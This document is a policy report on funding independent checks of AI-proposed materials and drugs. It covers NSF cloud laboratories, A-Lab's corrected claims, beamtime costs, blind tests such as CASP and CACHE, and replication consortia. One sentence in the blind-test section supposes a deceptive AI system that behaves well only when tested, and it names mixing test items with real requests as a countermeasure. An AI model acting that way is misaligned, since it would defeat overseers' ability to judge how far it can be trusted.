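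Automation is less suitable for tests that need patients, years of waiting, unusual equipment or skilled manual work. It also takes time to set up. If programming and debugging an experiment takes 80 hours, and automation then cuts staff time per sample from two hours to six minutes, the laboratory saves labour only after about 42 samples. A tester who wants to check one material three times should probably have a chemist do it by hand.

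Funders should watch for a bias toward claims that are easy to test, which cloud laboratories will attract whether or not anyone is about to act on them. For example, a robot can measure the strength of a new coating hundreds of times while nobody checks whether the coating sheds toxic dust after ten years outdoors.

### The US network

NSF first planned to spend up to $100 million on its network of "programmable cloud laboratories". The 2025 call for proposals allowed at most six sites, called nodes, each receiving up to $5 million a year for four years. In July 2026, NSF instead announced $380 million for 20 teams over four years, as part of the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI for scientific discovery.

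The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million to help the nodes adopt common data formats, share their protocols and publish results quickly. Its contribution is only about 5% of the total, but it pays for work that hosts might otherwise neglect. Another funder could pay for independent testing in the same way.

Most awards that hosts have announced are at or near the $20 million limit. Virginia Tech received $20 million to put its semiconductor facilities online (Virginia Tech, 2026), and Penn State received the same amount for a node with 21 partners. North Carolina State University also has $20 million, for chemistry and materials (Tomorrow's World Today, *National Science Foundation Funds a Network of Self-Driving Labs*). The University of Maryland received $17.3 million for a node that will study how to manufacture products with living cells (Maryland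 Today, *NSF Awards UMD $17.3M to Establish Autonomous Biomanufacturing Lab*). The University of California, Santa Barbara leads a node for advanced materials (Masuda, 2026, *UCSB to Lead National Cloud Laboratory for Advanced Materials*). Boston, Chicago, Utah and Georgia Tech also have nodes.

Outsiders will have to wait for most of this capacity. NSF's call gives each node up to two years to prepare for users from outside the original project. In the third and fourth years, nodes must reserve an unspecified percentage of their instrument time and staff for new users. Counting from the July 2026 announcement, outsiders could wait until mid-2028, two years before the grants end.

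The set-aside also depends on who the users are, not why they want the time. NSF's call lists seven example users, including students, start-ups and people running many variants of one experiment. None is specifically an outsider checking someone else's claim, although a research user could do that. NSF comes closest to describing such checks when it promises a "neutral, realistic, and rigorous environment" for demonstrating new laboratory techniques. It also asks nodes to run pilot projects on reliability and reproducibility. Those pilots would help people trust the machines, but they don't guarantee that anyone will use the machines to check AI proposals.

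Boston University's node shows why independence needs its own rules. Douglas Densmore, who leads the laboratory at its centre, also co-founded the biotechnology company Asimov. Asimov (2026) announced that it will expand the node's equipment for producing and measuring proteins and be one of the network's first users. It will design proteins by computer, test them at the node and use the results to improve its models.

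If Asimov's models predict that a protein will be easy to manufacture, a test on equipment that Asimov set up, in a laboratory its co-founder leads, is not independent verification. Another node would have to repeat the test. The partnership is not improper, since NSF encouraged nodes to find industrial partners, and the experiments may be excellent.

NSF expects to invest up to $75 million over five years in new instruments for the network, according to *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives*. The "super intelligence" in the programme's name means artificial intelligence, not machines that surpass humans. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*.

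### The Cloud LAB Act and other programmes

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act of 2026 (Cloud LAB Act, H.R. 7801), would fund cloud laboratories for longer. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 4 March with another Republican and two Democrats, and the House referred it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

The bill would direct NSF to set up a network of public and private cloud laboratories within 360 days of the bill becoming law. NSF would then fund at least two laboratories for eight years or more, followed by at least three others for six years or more. This depends on Congress providing the money, so a funder cannot count on it.

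Long awards would suit verification because testers want the same instruments and staff available when they recheck a result. The bill would also offer free or low-cost access for non-proprietary work. But it gives the laboratories two purposes, producing biological data for uses such as training AI models and helping researchers with their own projects. Like NSF's call, the bill does not reserve time for testing other people's claims.

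Canada invested earlier. Yang reports that the Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto, which develops self-driving laboratories, received $200 million in what was then the country's largest research grant. Denmark has a centre that uses automation to search for energy materials. The US Department of Energy plans to spend $30 million on four robotics projects, but $28 million of this depends on future budgets, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE taps 4 national labs for $30M robotics testbeds*. One of the four, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, will examine both whether the robot completed its movements and whether the automated experiment produced a scientifically valid result.

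### What went wrong at A-Lab

A-Lab was built to make inorganic materials that computers had predicted. Its software chose recipes using published research, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray diffraction machine examined the results. If a recipe failed, the software could try another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets (71%) in 17 days.

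Outside chemists disputed the claim that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds. They doubted that the X-ray data showed which compounds it had made, and they concluded that none of the 41 were new.

X-ray diffraction gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged, and software compares this pattern with the one predicted for the target. But two different arrangements can produce very similar patterns. For example, the target might have two metals in alternating positions, while the furnace produces a known compound in which the same metals are scattered at random over those positions. The strongest peaks may look almost the same. An experienced crystallographer would look for the weak extra peaks that only the ordered version should have, but software that checks for a good overall match could report a success. This kind of disorder, which the University of Florida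 team also ran into, was one of the critics' main concerns.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, in which they acknowledged the concerns about identification and said that the claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation". By "new", they had meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, which supported the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, and the corrected paper no longer counts them. Reviewers checked the re-analysis before the journal published it.

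A-Lab did better at making its targets than at discovering materials. If the re-analysis is right, the software correctly identified at least 90% of the products that it reported as successes. The claim that the materials were new held up much less well, and checking it required searching the literature for earlier reports of the same compounds rather than taking more X-ray scans. The A-Lab team also did the re-analysis itself. Peer review makes it more credible, but it would count as independent verification only if other chemists re-examined the samples or made new ones.

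A-Lab produced its results in 17 days, but the correction took almost 26 months. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a January 2026 review, repeats the original claim of 41 novel compounds and a 71% success rate. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February, also credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds. Both reviews may have been written before the correction appeared, but readers will keep finding the old figure.

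Automated synthesis without expert characterization can quickly produce false confirmations, and a faster laboratory needs more experts. If a laboratory makes 300 samples a day and a crystallographer needs half an hour to check each pattern, checking them all takes 150 hours a day, or about 19 full-time people. Two people could check about a tenth of them. They should start with surprising successes and results that somebody plans to act on, then add a random sample to estimate how often the software is wrong. A funder should budget for these salaries before buying another robot.

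### What a test costs

The best way to estimate the cost of an automated test is to divide a laboratory's yearly operating costs by the number of tests it completes. A rougher estimate can use the laboratory's grant and the number of tests it expects to run. The polymer node run by the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory has a $20 million grant, or $5 million a year if spent evenly. It expects to run 100 to 300 experiments a day once fully operational, and to open to outside researchers by the end of its second year, according to the University of Chicago's *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*.

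The table assumes 250 working days a year.

| What the calculation covers | Experiments | Grant money per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One year of full service, 300 a day | 75,000 | $67 |
| One year of full service, 100 a day | 25,000 | $200 |
| One year of full service, 50 a day because demand is low | 12,500 | $400 |
| Whole grant, with two years of service at 300 a day | 150,000 | $133 |
| Whole grant, with two years of service at 100 a day | 50,000 | $400 |

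These figures are more useful for comparing scenarios than for setting a price. They leave out the buildings and instruments the universities already owned, and they count money for training and software as spending on experiments. The throughput is also the host's own forecast.

A funder also cannot apply them to other laboratories, because "experiment" can mean very different things. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, in which robots treat and photograph tiny samples of cells. A-Lab tried to make 58 target materials in 17 days, or between three and four a day.

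Checking a claim also takes several experiments. Suppose testing the heat-resistant enzyme takes 20 runs, including repeats and controls, and a specialist who costs $800 a day spends four days planning the test and interpreting the data. At $200 a run, the machine time costs $4,000 and the specialist costs $3,200, or $7,200 in total. Cutting the price of a run to $67 would reduce the total to about $4,500. The total falls by only 37%, even though machine time is two-thirds cheaper, because the specialist still costs the same.

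A funder can get better numbers by asking for quotes. Ginkgo already lets scientists submit an experiment to its cloud laboratory, see an estimated cost and have robots run it. Scientific American reports that this service gets a handful of new inquiries a day, so the queue is probably short. Buying 20 tests there would show how much it costs to check a proposal today, long before most of NSF's nodes open to outsiders.

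### What kind of laboratory to fund

A funder has to choose between one large site and many smaller ones. Yang points out that automated laboratories need technicians and engineers to maintain their software and machines, which may favour larger facilities. A large site can also move fragile samples within the building instead of shipping them. But large sites can be expensive. A single Ginkgo system at the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cost $47 million, more than twice the maximum award for an NSF node.

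Several smaller sites can cover more fields, but they can check each other's results only if at least two of them can run the same test. If only one of twenty specialised nodes can measure a particular polymer, an independent check of that measurement is no easier to get than before. NSF wants nodes with similar interests to work together, and Boston University's Densmore talks of experiments moving from one laboratory to another. Running the whole experiment at two sites would be more useful for verification.

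The two laboratories should also differ in ways that could affect the result. Ginkgo Bioworks expects to supply robots and software to the nodes at Caltech, Maryland and Northwestern University. Common equipment makes it easier to transfer a protocol, but the three nodes may then share faults. A funder could keep the protocol the same and require a different instrument or analysis program for the second test.

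The choice between general and specialised equipment depends on how well a funder can predict what will need testing. Specialised machines are usually cheaper when thousands of similar samples arrive every week, as they do at Recursion. General equipment, such as Ginkgo's robotic carts, costs more to program for each new job but can test unexpected proposals. Dangerous proposals probably won't arrive in uniform batches, so a funder interested in safety has more reason to pay for general equipment. Even general equipment can't test everything, since a cart that handles liquids can't melt metals, for example.

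Charging users helps a laboratory pay its staff and discourages people from booking time they don't need. But the people most willing to pay will often be developers who hope for a favorable result. A patient group that doubts a company's drug claim may have no money for a test. Free access solves that problem, but users may fill the machines with unimportant work.

NSF's call for proposals made the nodes' financial viability after the grant a key criterion, so hosts have good reason to look for paying customers before 2030. An independent funder could pay the laboratory's normal price on behalf of testers who have no stake in the result, and require them to publish what they find, so that the developer has no say in the outcome.

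For most funders, buying time and expert labour on existing machines looks better than building another laboratory, because the government has already spent far more on equipment than most philanthropies could. Building makes sense when nobody can run an important test, or when every laboratory that can has ties to the developers.

### Signs that the money is not working

The clearest warning sign would be a node that mainly serves its host. A funder should ask what share of instrument hours goes to people unconnected to the host university, its partners or its staff's companies. The number of registered users is less informative, because 200 outsiders might run one trial experiment each while the host uses the machines the rest of the year. Georgia Tech expects its node to serve more than 400 researchers from 150 organisations, over half of them remotely, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Tech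 to lead $18.1M AI-powered national research lab* (2026). If nearly all the hours in 2029 go to Georgia Tech's own projects, the node will have failed as a shared laboratory even if it reaches those numbers.

Results that differ between nodes are another bad sign, though some variation is normal. The University of Utah's *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven 'Cloud Laboratories'* (2026) explains that supposedly identical quantum devices often behave differently because people make so much of them by hand. Utah's node will standardise the manual steps and record every setting. It will also test new instruments and software at a partner site in Arkansas before using them in its main laboratory. An easy way to check whether this works is to send the same samples to two nodes without telling the staff at either what to expect.

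Some of those samples should be duds. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, a proposal that passed one test had a 64% chance of being true. If the laboratory passed 15% of the false proposals instead of 5%, that chance would fall to 37%, yet the laboratory would look more successful because it would confirm 215 proposals instead of 125.

Idle machines waste money, as the cost table shows, but the fix depends on why they are idle. If they break down often, the laboratory needs more technicians. If few people book them, the laboratory may be too hard to use, or there may be little demand for the tests it offers. NSF required applicants to state how many hours each instrument would be available, so a funder can compare the hours promised with the hours delivered and the hours used. A little spare time is useful because an urgent safety test should not have to wait behind a month of routine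 work.

A busy laboratory can still fail to check any proposal that somebody is about to use, because its robots might spend all their time producing training data for AI models or helping companies improve their own designs. The funder should ask each laboratory how many outside claims it tested last year, how many of them failed, and whether it published the failures. If a laboratory confirmed every claim, either the claims were unusually good or there is a problem with its tests.

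## Opening national laboratories and running public test programmes

Software that analyses data from an ordinary X-ray machine can misidentify a disordered crystal as an ordered one, as critics suspected A-Lab's software had done. National laboratories have better instruments for settling such questions, but outside researchers compete for time on them. A funder could pay to open more of that time to people who check AI proposals. It could also pay for public blind tests, in which AI developers submit their predictions before anyone has measured the results.

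### What the large instruments add

A synchrotron is a ring, often several hundred metres around, in which electrons travel at close to the speed of light and give off intense X-rays when magnets bend their path. The X-rays feed dozens of *beamlines*, stations that each specialise in a few kinds of measurement. The beam is far brighter than a laboratory X-ray source, so it can reveal the faint peaks that only the ordered version of a crystal produces. Scientists can also tune the X-rays to an energy that one metal absorbs strongly, which helps distinguish two metals that otherwise look nearly the same.

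Neutrons can reveal details of a material that X-rays miss. The DOE Office of Science's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* explains that neutrons can locate hydrogen atoms and distinguish isotopes of the same element. Because neutrons have no electric charge, they also pass through the surface of a sample, which lets researchers measure what is inside. Neutrons are also good for finding lithium, which X-rays barely detect next to heavier elements. If a laboratory made one of GNoME's 528 possible battery materials, a neutron experiment could show where the lithium sits.

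An electron microscope can image columns of atoms and map the elements in a region a few billionths of a metre wide. For the methanol catalyst, it might reveal specks of another metal that are the actual catalyst. But it examines so little of the sample that chemists can easily miss a contaminant elsewhere, so they usually also analyse the whole powder.

Most proposals don't need national laboratories or public test programmes. If an ordinary X-ray pattern shows that the wrong compound formed, a chemist can stop there and use the synchrotron only for samples that look right but might not be.

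### From an application to data

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs 12 user facilities for this kind of work: five X-ray sources, two neutron sources and five nanoscience centres, which have electron microscopes. More than 13,000 scientists and engineers used them in fiscal year 2024.

To get beam time, a team writes a proposal that explains its question, names a beamline and asks for a number of shifts. Staff check that the experiment is feasible and safe, and outside scientists score it. The facility then assigns time in order of score until none is left. When the team's turn comes, a beamline scientist helps mount the samples and align the beam, and the team often measures day and night for a few days. Turning the detector readings into a structure can take weeks more.

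Many facilities, including the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, take most applications in two rounds a year. If the deadline falls four months before a seven-month cycle begins, a successful team waits between four and 11 months for beam time, and one that just missed the deadline waits up to six months longer. Some beamlines handle simple jobs faster. One at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, for example, has for years measured powders that users send by post.

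DOE generally charges researchers nothing for time at its facilities if they will publish their results, and full cost if they won't. This suits independent verification, because a tester who has no money but is willing to publish can still apply. The review process is less suitable because reviewers look for scientific merit and may prefer a new idea to a careful check of someone else's, even when a company is about to use the material.

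### How much time people ask for and get

Users of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley received 51% of the beam time they requested for January to July 2026, according to the facility's *General User Proposal Score Statistics*. The share ranged from 23% to 94%, depending on the beamline. The beamline chemists use to determine the structure of small-molecule crystals awarded 83% of the time requested. One beamline for watching the surface of a catalyst react with a gas awarded only 27%, all of it to proposals that scored 1.36 or better on a scale where lower is better.

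Researchers request 3.6 times as much beam time as the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee can provide, so they get roughly 28% of what they ask for. These figures are only a rough guide to the shortage, because some teams ask for more than they need and others don't bother to apply.

The DOE Office of Science also gives each facility's budget and operating hours. The table uses fiscal years, which end in September.

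| Facility | 2025 budget | Hours delivered, 2025 | 2026 budget | Hours planned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Photon Source | $202M | 4,809 | $224M | 4,000 |
| National Synchrotron Light Source II | $158M | 4,783 | $189M | 4,000 |
| Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource | $69M | 5,106 | $86M | 4,080 |
| Advanced Light Source | $120M | 2,583 | $134M | 1,850 |
| Linac Coherent Light Source | $236M | 7,053 | $234M | 4,360 |
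| Spallation Neutron Source | $226M | 4,364 | $153M | 3,956 |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | $148M | 1,383 | $145M | 2,924 |

The 2026 budgets for the two neutron sources (the last two rows) exclude $150 million that the sources received from earlier years' funds. Upgrades partly explain the lost hours at the Advanced Light Source and the Linac Coherent Light Source.

The combined budget for the top three rows rises by 16% between 2025 and 2026, while their hours fall by 18%. DOE attributes rising operating costs generally to staff, electricity, maintenance, materials, computing and the expense of running newly upgraded equipment. Operating money therefore looks like the main limit at these three. National Synchrotron Light Source II, on Long Island, has 29 beamlines and room for about 30 more, but DOE's 2027 budget request defers the construction project that would add the next group.

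Some instruments, such as the catalyst beamlines, are also scarce. But the High Flux Isotope Reactor delivered only 61% of its planned hours in 2025, a shortfall that more beamlines would not have helped with.

Staff could soon become the tightest limit. The 2027 request would keep spending on the facilities roughly level or raise it, but cut research on X-ray and neutron scattering by 75% and research on making new materials by 55%. The number of scientists, students and technicians supported by the whole programme would fall from 11,460 to 8,940. The machines would still run, but fewer people would know how to prepare samples and interpret results.

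Dividing a facility's budget by its beamline hours gives a rough hourly cost for a check. If all 29 beamlines on Long Island run for all 4,000 hours planned in 2026, each hour costs about $1,630, and a three-day experiment costs about $117,000. By the same calculation, a three-day experiment at the Spallation Neutron Source costs about $196,000, using 2025 figures and its 19 beamlines. If a robot measured 100 powders in a day on Long Island, each sample would cost about $390.

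A small funder can't easily buy more hours, because the whole ring has to run even for a single beamline. It could instead pay a specialist to prepare samples and analyse data for independent testers, and ask the facility to set aside a few shifts a month for them. A tenth of one Long Island beamline's time would provide 50 eight-hour shifts a year, worth about $650,000 at the average cost.

### What the Genesis Mission has paid for

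The Genesis Mission, which includes the National Science Foundation's cloud-laboratory network, could have added testing capacity at the national laboratories. But DOE's part of it has so far put more emphasis on computing and AI models.

In December 2025, DOE awarded $320 million for the Genesis Mission's shared platform. The awards included 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and software to control large experiments, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In July 2026, DOE selected 278 research projects, with $293 million available, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. National laboratories lead 87 of them and universities lead 168.

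DOE announced another 12 projects, worth $159 million, on 8 October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several that are mainly computational, such as a simulated copy of a fusion device and faster calculations in particle physics. AXIS, which aims to extract rare-earth elements more efficiently, includes physical tests. AI models will propose molecules that bind certain rare-earth ions and release them when researchers apply a voltage, and the team will check the predictions with laboratory experiments and neutrons, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. This is real verification, though the team will be checking its own proposals. DOE published only a combined total for the 12 awards, so outsiders can't tell how much will pay for experiments.

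Companies have mostly contributed computing too. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that they have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to AI models and similar help. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promises $4 million of access to its coding tool and $3 million of model use for two scientific campaigns. One of these would separate problems that AI can solve with existing knowledge from those that still need physical evidence. This could help laboratories decide what to test, but OpenAI is not offering to pay for the tests.

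DOE's 2027 budget is unsettled, and the department is running on a temporary measure at 2026 levels until 11 December. The White House's *The President's 2027 Budget* asks for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. The DOE Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes cutting the office's budget by $1.1 billion. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices.

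Most of the Genesis money came from existing sources, either DOE's regular budget or funds that the laboratories control, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A private funder should still ask a laboratory whether a grant for testing would add to its operating budget or replace money that DOE then moves elsewhere.

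Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Washington state, has gone further than most in automating experiments. In its Autonomy Studio, a robot carries samples to a microscope for analysis. Another team is building a self-driving laboratory to recover minerals such as lithium and cobalt, with software that proposes experiments, analyses the data and revises its hypothesis. PNNL paid for the studio from its own research funds, according to its *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026).

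PNNL also has AMP2, a robotic platform for studying microbes that grow without oxygen. It belongs to a user facility, so outside scientists can apply to use it. In March 2026, its team was still working toward letting AI choose which samples to run, but verification doesn't need that capability. PNNL is involved in 42 of the projects that DOE selected in July and leads 16 of them. According to PNNL, most of the 16 use AI to model, predict or control things such as water supplies or underground fractures.

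Partnerships with companies raise the same problem as Asimov's work at Boston University. The National Laboratory of the Rockies is leading a project with Lila Sciences to identify how electric charge moves through semiconductors (NLR, 2026). If Lila later proposes a new semiconductor, a different laboratory should check it.

### Are instruments a safer bet than ideas?

Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by someone who works in philanthropy, argues that public money should shift from ideas to instruments as AI makes ideas easier to produce. If a hypothesis is wrong, the grant for it is wasted, except for what researchers may learn from the failure. Researchers can keep using a microscope to test new hypotheses. The essay calls spending on instruments "hypothesis-agnostic".

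Companies build too few instruments such as synchrotrons. A synchrotron costs a great deal to build but comparatively little to use for one more experiment, and no single company needs one often enough to justify the price. Many organisations would benefit from sharing one, but each would rather someone else paid for it.

A funder who backs a single hypothesis with a 5% chance of being right will probably end up with nothing. Building an instrument that tests 100 unrelated hypotheses with the same odds gives a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that is right. But the funder could get that 99.4% chance by paying for 100 tests on existing instruments, which avoids the risk that a new one arrives late, costs too much or does the wrong job.

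New instruments often arrive late. DOE approved the case for a second target station at the Spallation Neutron Source in January 2009 and now expects to start operating it in 2040. It will cost about $2 billion to build and another $59 million a year to run. DOE could declare the project complete with only three working beamlines. DOE expects the European Spallation Source in Sweden to provide neutrons by 2027, though at less than half its designed power at first. A machine due in 2040 won't help a funder who is worried about AI proposals that people will act on this decade.

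Upgrading an old machine can temporarily worsen the shortage. The Advanced Light Source is replacing its electron ring, and DOE says the project will exceed its $590 million budget. DOE plans only 1,515 user hours there in 2027, compared with 2,583 delivered in 2025. Adding beamlines to a working ring is less disruptive. The Long Island synchrotron has grown from seven beamlines to 29 since 2015, or about two a year.

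Instruments are also less neutral between hypotheses than the essay suggests. The second target station will produce low-energy neutrons, which are best for studying polymers, biological materials and magnets. It can't be used to test whether a drug damages the liver. Whoever chooses an instrument is betting on which kinds of proposals will need testing many years later.

Existing users will compete for any new time too. If people who check AI proposals make 5% of the requests for a new $10 million beamline, and their requests are approved at the same rate as everyone else's, they will get 5% of its time. The funder will have spent $10 million to give them $500,000 worth of capacity. Reserving time for them in the grant agreement would avoid this, but it would annoy the other users.

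The essay makes a good case to a government that plans decades ahead, but a philanthropist who wants fewer people to act on untested proposals would do better to pay for reserved shifts and specialists at existing facilities.

### Blind tests

A blind test helps people judge how far to trust an AI system's next proposal, which checking proposals one at a time does not. Organisers collect the system's predictions before anyone has measured the outcomes, then report every hit and miss, so developers can't quietly drop their failures or adjust their methods once they know the answers.

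The best-known example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which began in 1994 and normally runs every two years. Laboratories that have just solved a protein's structure, or are about to, keep the structure secret and give the organisers only the amino acid sequence. The time allowed for predicting the structure is typically three days for automated servers and about three weeks for other teams. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

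CASP's main score starts by laying the prediction over the real structure. The assessors find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom) and take the average:

score = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

If 70% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 89.5 out of 100.

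In the 2020 round, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4. DeepMind later reported a median error in backbone position of 0.96 ångströms across 87 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold on their own), against 2.8 for the next best method. Scientists had good reason to believe this result, because rivals had attempted the same proteins without knowing the answers. The result did not show that DeepMind's later systems could place a drug inside a protein, and AlphaFold 3 often did this incorrectly.

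CASP is cheap for its organisers because it uses protein structures that other researchers were already paying to solve. Nobody is already testing the drug molecules an AI system proposes, so the organisers of a blind test of drug discovery have to buy and measure the molecules themselves.

CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, is a public test programme whose organisers choose a protein involved in a disease and invite teams to pick molecules that they expect to bind to it. The organisers buy the molecules and test them all in the same laboratory. Teams whose molecules seem to bind can then choose similar molecules for a second round, which helps to separate real binding from flukes.

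The first CACHE challenge asked teams to find molecules that bind to part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. No molecule was known to bind there. The organisers reported in 2024 that 23 teams had chosen 1,955 molecules, of which 73 (3.7%) appeared to bind in the first round. After a second round and a second kind of measurement, only seven families of molecules still appeared to bind, and even the best bound weakly compared with most drugs. Methods that used machine learning did about as well as simply checking huge numbers of molecules by computer.

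These results are useful to anyone considering skipping a test. For this protein, about 96% of the predictions failed the first experiment, and many that passed it failed later ones. The rate could be very different for another protein, and CACHE measures whether a molecule binds, not whether it is safe to take. An organiser concerned mainly with safety could instead ask AI systems to predict which molecules are toxic to liver cells, then test those predictions.

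### Running blind tests all year

AI developers now release new models every few months, so a test that runs every two years will often cover systems that people have stopped using. A continuous programme could open a new round every month. It would need a steady supply of questions whose answers nobody knows, because a new model may have been trained on last year's published results. It would also need a secure record of each prediction and laboratory time booked in advance.

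Organisers should run a fixed version of each AI system themselves where they can. Otherwise a developer might have its chemists improve the system's list of molecules by hand, or enter only the challenges it expects to win. Each round should also include some molecules chosen at random and some chosen by human experts, to show what the AI system adds.

Small test rounds can't reliably rank AI systems. Suppose one system's true hit rate is 3.7% and another's is 7.4%. If organisers tested 100 molecules from each, the systems would average about four and seven hits, and luck could easily reverse the order. Organisers would need to test about 600 molecules from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 100 molecules per system each month, this would take six months.

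If each molecule costs $300 to buy and test, those 1,200 molecules cost $360,000. Three staff at $200,000 a year each would bring the annual budget to $960,000, or $800 per molecule. On these illustrative figures, a philanthropist could probably afford a serious programme for one kind of protein. Covering many kinds of proteins and measuring toxicity too would cost far more.

A materials programme could copy the University of Florida experiment. Organisers would pick 34 compounds and ask several AI systems which structure each mix of elements would form, or whether it would separate into other substances. They would lock the answers before a laboratory melted the elements together and measured the products. Every result would be informative, because a system that correctly predicts a failure also saves chemists time.

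Blind tests can't replace checks on the particular proposals people are about to use. A system with a 90% success rate still gets one in ten wrong, and the rate doesn't show which ones. A deceptive system could also behave well only when tested, though mixing test questions with ordinary user requests would make this harder.

### Reference materials and measurement standards

Blind tests and independent checks both depend on measurements that are comparable between laboratories. If two laboratories test the same AI-designed crystal and disagree about its structure, the samples might differ, or one machine might be out of adjustment. What helps to settle this is a *reference material*, a sample with a property that a trusted institute has measured carefully and published with a stated uncertainty.

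The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, sells a powder of lanthanum hexaboride for checking X-ray diffraction machines. Its atoms repeat every 4.157 ångströms. If a laboratory measures 4.161, its machine reads about 0.1% too high, and the staff can correct it before they assess any new material.

A new AI-designed material has no reference sample, but testers can often make a useful substitute. To test whether software can detect disorder, chemists could mix the ordered and disordered forms of a known compound in measured proportions, such as 95 to 5. They would send the mixtures to several laboratories without saying which was which. If the software classified every sample as perfectly ordered, nobody should rely on it to confirm the structure of a similar AI-designed crystal.

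Laboratories also need shared instructions for preparing samples, choosing which properties to measure, running controls and deciding in advance what counts as a pass. A small grant is well spent on reference samples and instructions, because one batch of samples can supply hundreds of laboratories and any number can use the same instructions. A funder could start with a measurement that laboratories often get wrong, commission a batch of reference mixtures for it, and require every laboratory it supports to test one of them before testing each set of AI proposals.

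## Paying consortia to replicate results

Blind tests show how often an AI system is right. A funder may also need to know whether other laboratories can reproduce one particular result, such as a finding that a drug seems to stop cancer cells growing. In a replication consortium, several laboratories repeat such studies under a shared plan, usually with one organisation handling the money and paperwork. Three large projects have tried this, each taking about seven years or more.

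### How a consortium repeats a study

KIRA6, a drug from Co-Scientist's list, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar and of a non-malignant line at 180. To replicate this result, for example, a consortium would first state a claim it can test. "KIRA6 could treat leukaemia" is too vague, but "KIRA6 inhibits this leukaemia line at a much lower dose than it inhibits the control line" is specific enough. The consortium should publish its list of claims before starting, so that everyone can see which replications it later abandons.

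Next the consortium needs the protocol and the materials. Staff have to find out how many cells went into each well, what the cells grew in, how long the drug stayed on them and how the original team measured growth. Papers usually leave some of this out, so staff ask the original team for the missing details. They also buy the cells from a bank that has confirmed their identity, because laboratories sometimes study mislabelled cells without knowing it. Buying the drug from a different supplier would show whether an impurity in the first batch caused the effect.

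*Replication studies in the Netherlands* (2024), which draws on researchers' own experience of replication, argues that replicating teams often need to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its protocol. For example, if the first team never checked whether the solvent alone harms the cells, an exact copy would repeat the mistake. The consortium can add the missing control and keep everything else the same.

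The laboratories then agree on the analysis before they collect any data, because a team that chooses its analysis afterwards can try several and report the one it likes best. Their plan fixes the sample size, the reasons for excluding a measurement, the statistical test and the result that would count as success. Outside reviewers check the plan, and the original authors can object while there is still time to change the experiment.

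Several sites carry out the plan, ideally with coded vials so that the people measuring growth don't know which cells received the drug. If one site sees an effect and two don't, the consortium looks for differences between the sites, such as the brand of growth medium. An effect that depends on one brand probably won't help patients.

Finally, the consortium judges the outcome by more than one criterion. Suppose three sites find that KIRA6 halves the growth of the leukaemia line at 30, 40 and 50 nanomolar respectively. All three find that it halves the growth of the control line at 180 nanomolar, as in the original experiment. The drug still inhibits the cancer cells at a lower dose than the control cells, so the claim replicates in direction. But the average dose needed for the cancer cells is four times the original one, and the gap between cancer and control cells has shrunk from 18-fold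 to 4.5-fold. Anyone considering giving the drug to patients needs to know both that the direction replicated and that the gap was smaller.

### What three large projects found

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2021. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, organised it with Science Exchange, a company that connects scientists with contract laboratories. They set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and finished only 50, from 23 papers.

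Much of the trouble came before the lab work began. None of the 193 experiments was published in enough detail to design a full repeat without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors did not reply or were no help. Once work had started, two-thirds of the reviewed protocols needed changes. The project had a $1.3 million grant for 50 replications, or $26,000 each, but spent about $50,000 per paper, according to Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026).

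The typical effect in the replications was 85% smaller than the original. The organisers judged each effect by up to five criteria, and 46% of effects met more criteria than they failed. That figure may not apply to cancer research as a whole, or even to the 53 papers. Work by scientists who keep good records is easier to replicate and may also be more reliable, so the experiments that were not repeated might have had a lower success rate.

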